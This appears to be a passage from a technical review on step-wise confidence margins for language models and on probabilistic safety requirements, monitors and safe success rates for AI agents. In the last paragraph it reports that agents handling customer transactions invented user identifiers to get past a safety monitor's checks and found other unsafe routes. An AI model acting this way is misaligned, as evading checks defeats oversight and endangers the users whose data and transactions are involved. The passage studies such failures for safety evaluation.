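Mao, Venkat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence over Time*, split a language model's answer into steps and measure confidence in each step as the average probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote. Every language model already produces these probabilities. If the formula is "always, confidence is at least 0.7" and the steps score 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6, the margin is 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1. Mao and colleagues search for formulas whose margins separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

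This margin measures confidence, and a model can be confidently wrong or harmful. The margin is also hard to compare between questions. Mao and colleagues found that the best thresholds varied widely by question, so they trained a second network to choose them. The earlier *Temporalizing Confidence* (2025) smooths the confidence signal before computing the margin, which can raise the signal's lowest value and therefore the margin of an "always" formula.

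As with the softmax cart policies, the worst-case margin over all possible outputs is the same for a well-trained language model and a poor one, unless the sampling method discards unlikely tokens. Language models choose each token with a softmax, which gives every token a nonzero probability, so both models can produce the same worst output.

Dantas and colleagues argue that safety requirements for such agents should be probabilistic, for example that the chance of accessing data without authentication is below 0.01. Only one of the 38 studies they review takes a probabilistic approach. Its method learns a model of the agent's behaviour from past runs and warns when a violation becomes likely. In tests on household agents, this reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%.

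They also recommend measuring whole tasks with a safe success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes both correctly and safely. In one study of agents that handle customer transactions, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but the safe success rate stayed below 5% in most settings. The agents invented user identifiers to get past the checks and found other unsafe routes. For the robots above, the safe success rate can be computed by subtracting unsafe successes from all successes. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 has a success rate of 81.9% but a safe success rate of 44.2%.
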